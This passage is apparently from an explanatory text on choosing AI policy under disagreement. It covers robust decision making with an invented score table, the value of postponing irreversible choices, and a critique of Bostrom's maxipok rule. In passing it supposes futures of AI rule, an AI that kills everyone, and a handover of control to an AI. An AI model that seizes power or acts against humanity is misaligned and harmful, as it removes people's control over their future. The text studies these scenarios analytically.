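Humanists, progressives and liberals all put a massacre last. Moving probability from a massacre to any of their three futures is therefore an improvement for everyone, however strongly they feel and however they rank the rest. Making it harder to design a deadly pathogen may be such an improvement. But a policy that halves the chance of a massacre while making Guardianship much more likely than Stagnation is not, because humanists and liberals could reasonably think the reduced risk of a massacre doesn't justify the greater chance of Guardianship.

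*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, is useful when no policy is best for everyone or in every scenario. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. They test a candidate, use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. A small example, with invented scores from 0 to 100:

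| Policy | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control | A rival breaks agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Ban superintelligence | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| Build in stages, with a right to stop | 80 | 55 | 45 |

If 40 is the lowest acceptable score, building in stages is the only policy that passes in every column. It also has the smallest maximum *regret* (the shortfall from the best policy in a given scenario), at 20, compared with 50 for the ban and 70 for building fast. The analyst can repeat the test with scores based on Ana's values, then Ben's and Farid's. If one policy passes every time, all three can agree on it even if they want different futures.

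Choosing a robust policy can mean accepting a lower expected score. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI is easy to control, and divides the remaining probability equally between the other columns, gets an expected score of 86 from building fast and only 74 from building in stages. The result also depends on the minimum score and on which scenarios the analyst includes. As with the Borda count, adding a new policy to the table can change how regret ranks the old ones. Sometimes no policy passes, most likely when Ben and Farid find every form of AI rule unacceptable and every alternative carries a serious risk of extinction.

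People who can't agree on a destination may still agree to keep their options open. Suppose that either Guardianship or Successors is worth 100 and the other is worth 0, but nobody knows which. Committing to one now has an expected value of 50. If a century of reflection has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the answer, waiting is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

But if there is also a 30 per cent chance of a massacre during that century, the value of waiting falls to 0.7 × 70 = 49, and it would be slightly better to commit.

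*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests practical ways to postpone permanent decisions, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These measures would favor some people's preferences over others'. The delay would harm a patient whom a superintelligence could have cured, and a humanist may not want to preserve the option of replacing humanity at all. Institutions would also need a lot of power to stop anyone from closing off options, and might become permanent themselves.

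### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb *maxipok*. It seems to require very little agreement, because people who follow it have to distinguish existential catastrophes from other outcomes but don't have to rank those other outcomes.

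*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the rule treats all those futures alike, although they may differ enormously in value. In its main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone on Earth, and the chance that this happens within the century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also permanently lower the value of the future by 5 per cent by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with *P*′ and *K*′ for the same quantities under a world government. Then

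change in expected value = (*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

If *K* is 100, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Someone following maxipok would count only the first term, which is positive, and so would choose the world government. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

Maxipok would be nearly right if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and no action could produce anything in between. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Groups with different values could also divide space between them, and the value of the whole would then depend on how much territory each held.

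Another defence of maxipok is that every change short of extinction fades over a long enough period. But lock-in enforced by AI might not fade. Even if the defence succeeded, it would support a different rule: preserve any civilisation that descends from ours, including one built by an AI that had killed everyone.

A supporter of maxipok can also reply that the worst kinds of lock-in already count as existential catastrophes because they destroy most of the future's value, so the rule overlooks only smaller losses. Counting them makes the rule more accurate, but people will find it harder to agree on which outcomes are OK, because they have to decide how much loss is too much. Ana would probably count Guardianship as an OK outcome, and Ben would not. If a handover to a kind AI reduced the risk of extinction, maxipok would lead Ana to support it, but Ben could oppose it under the same rule.
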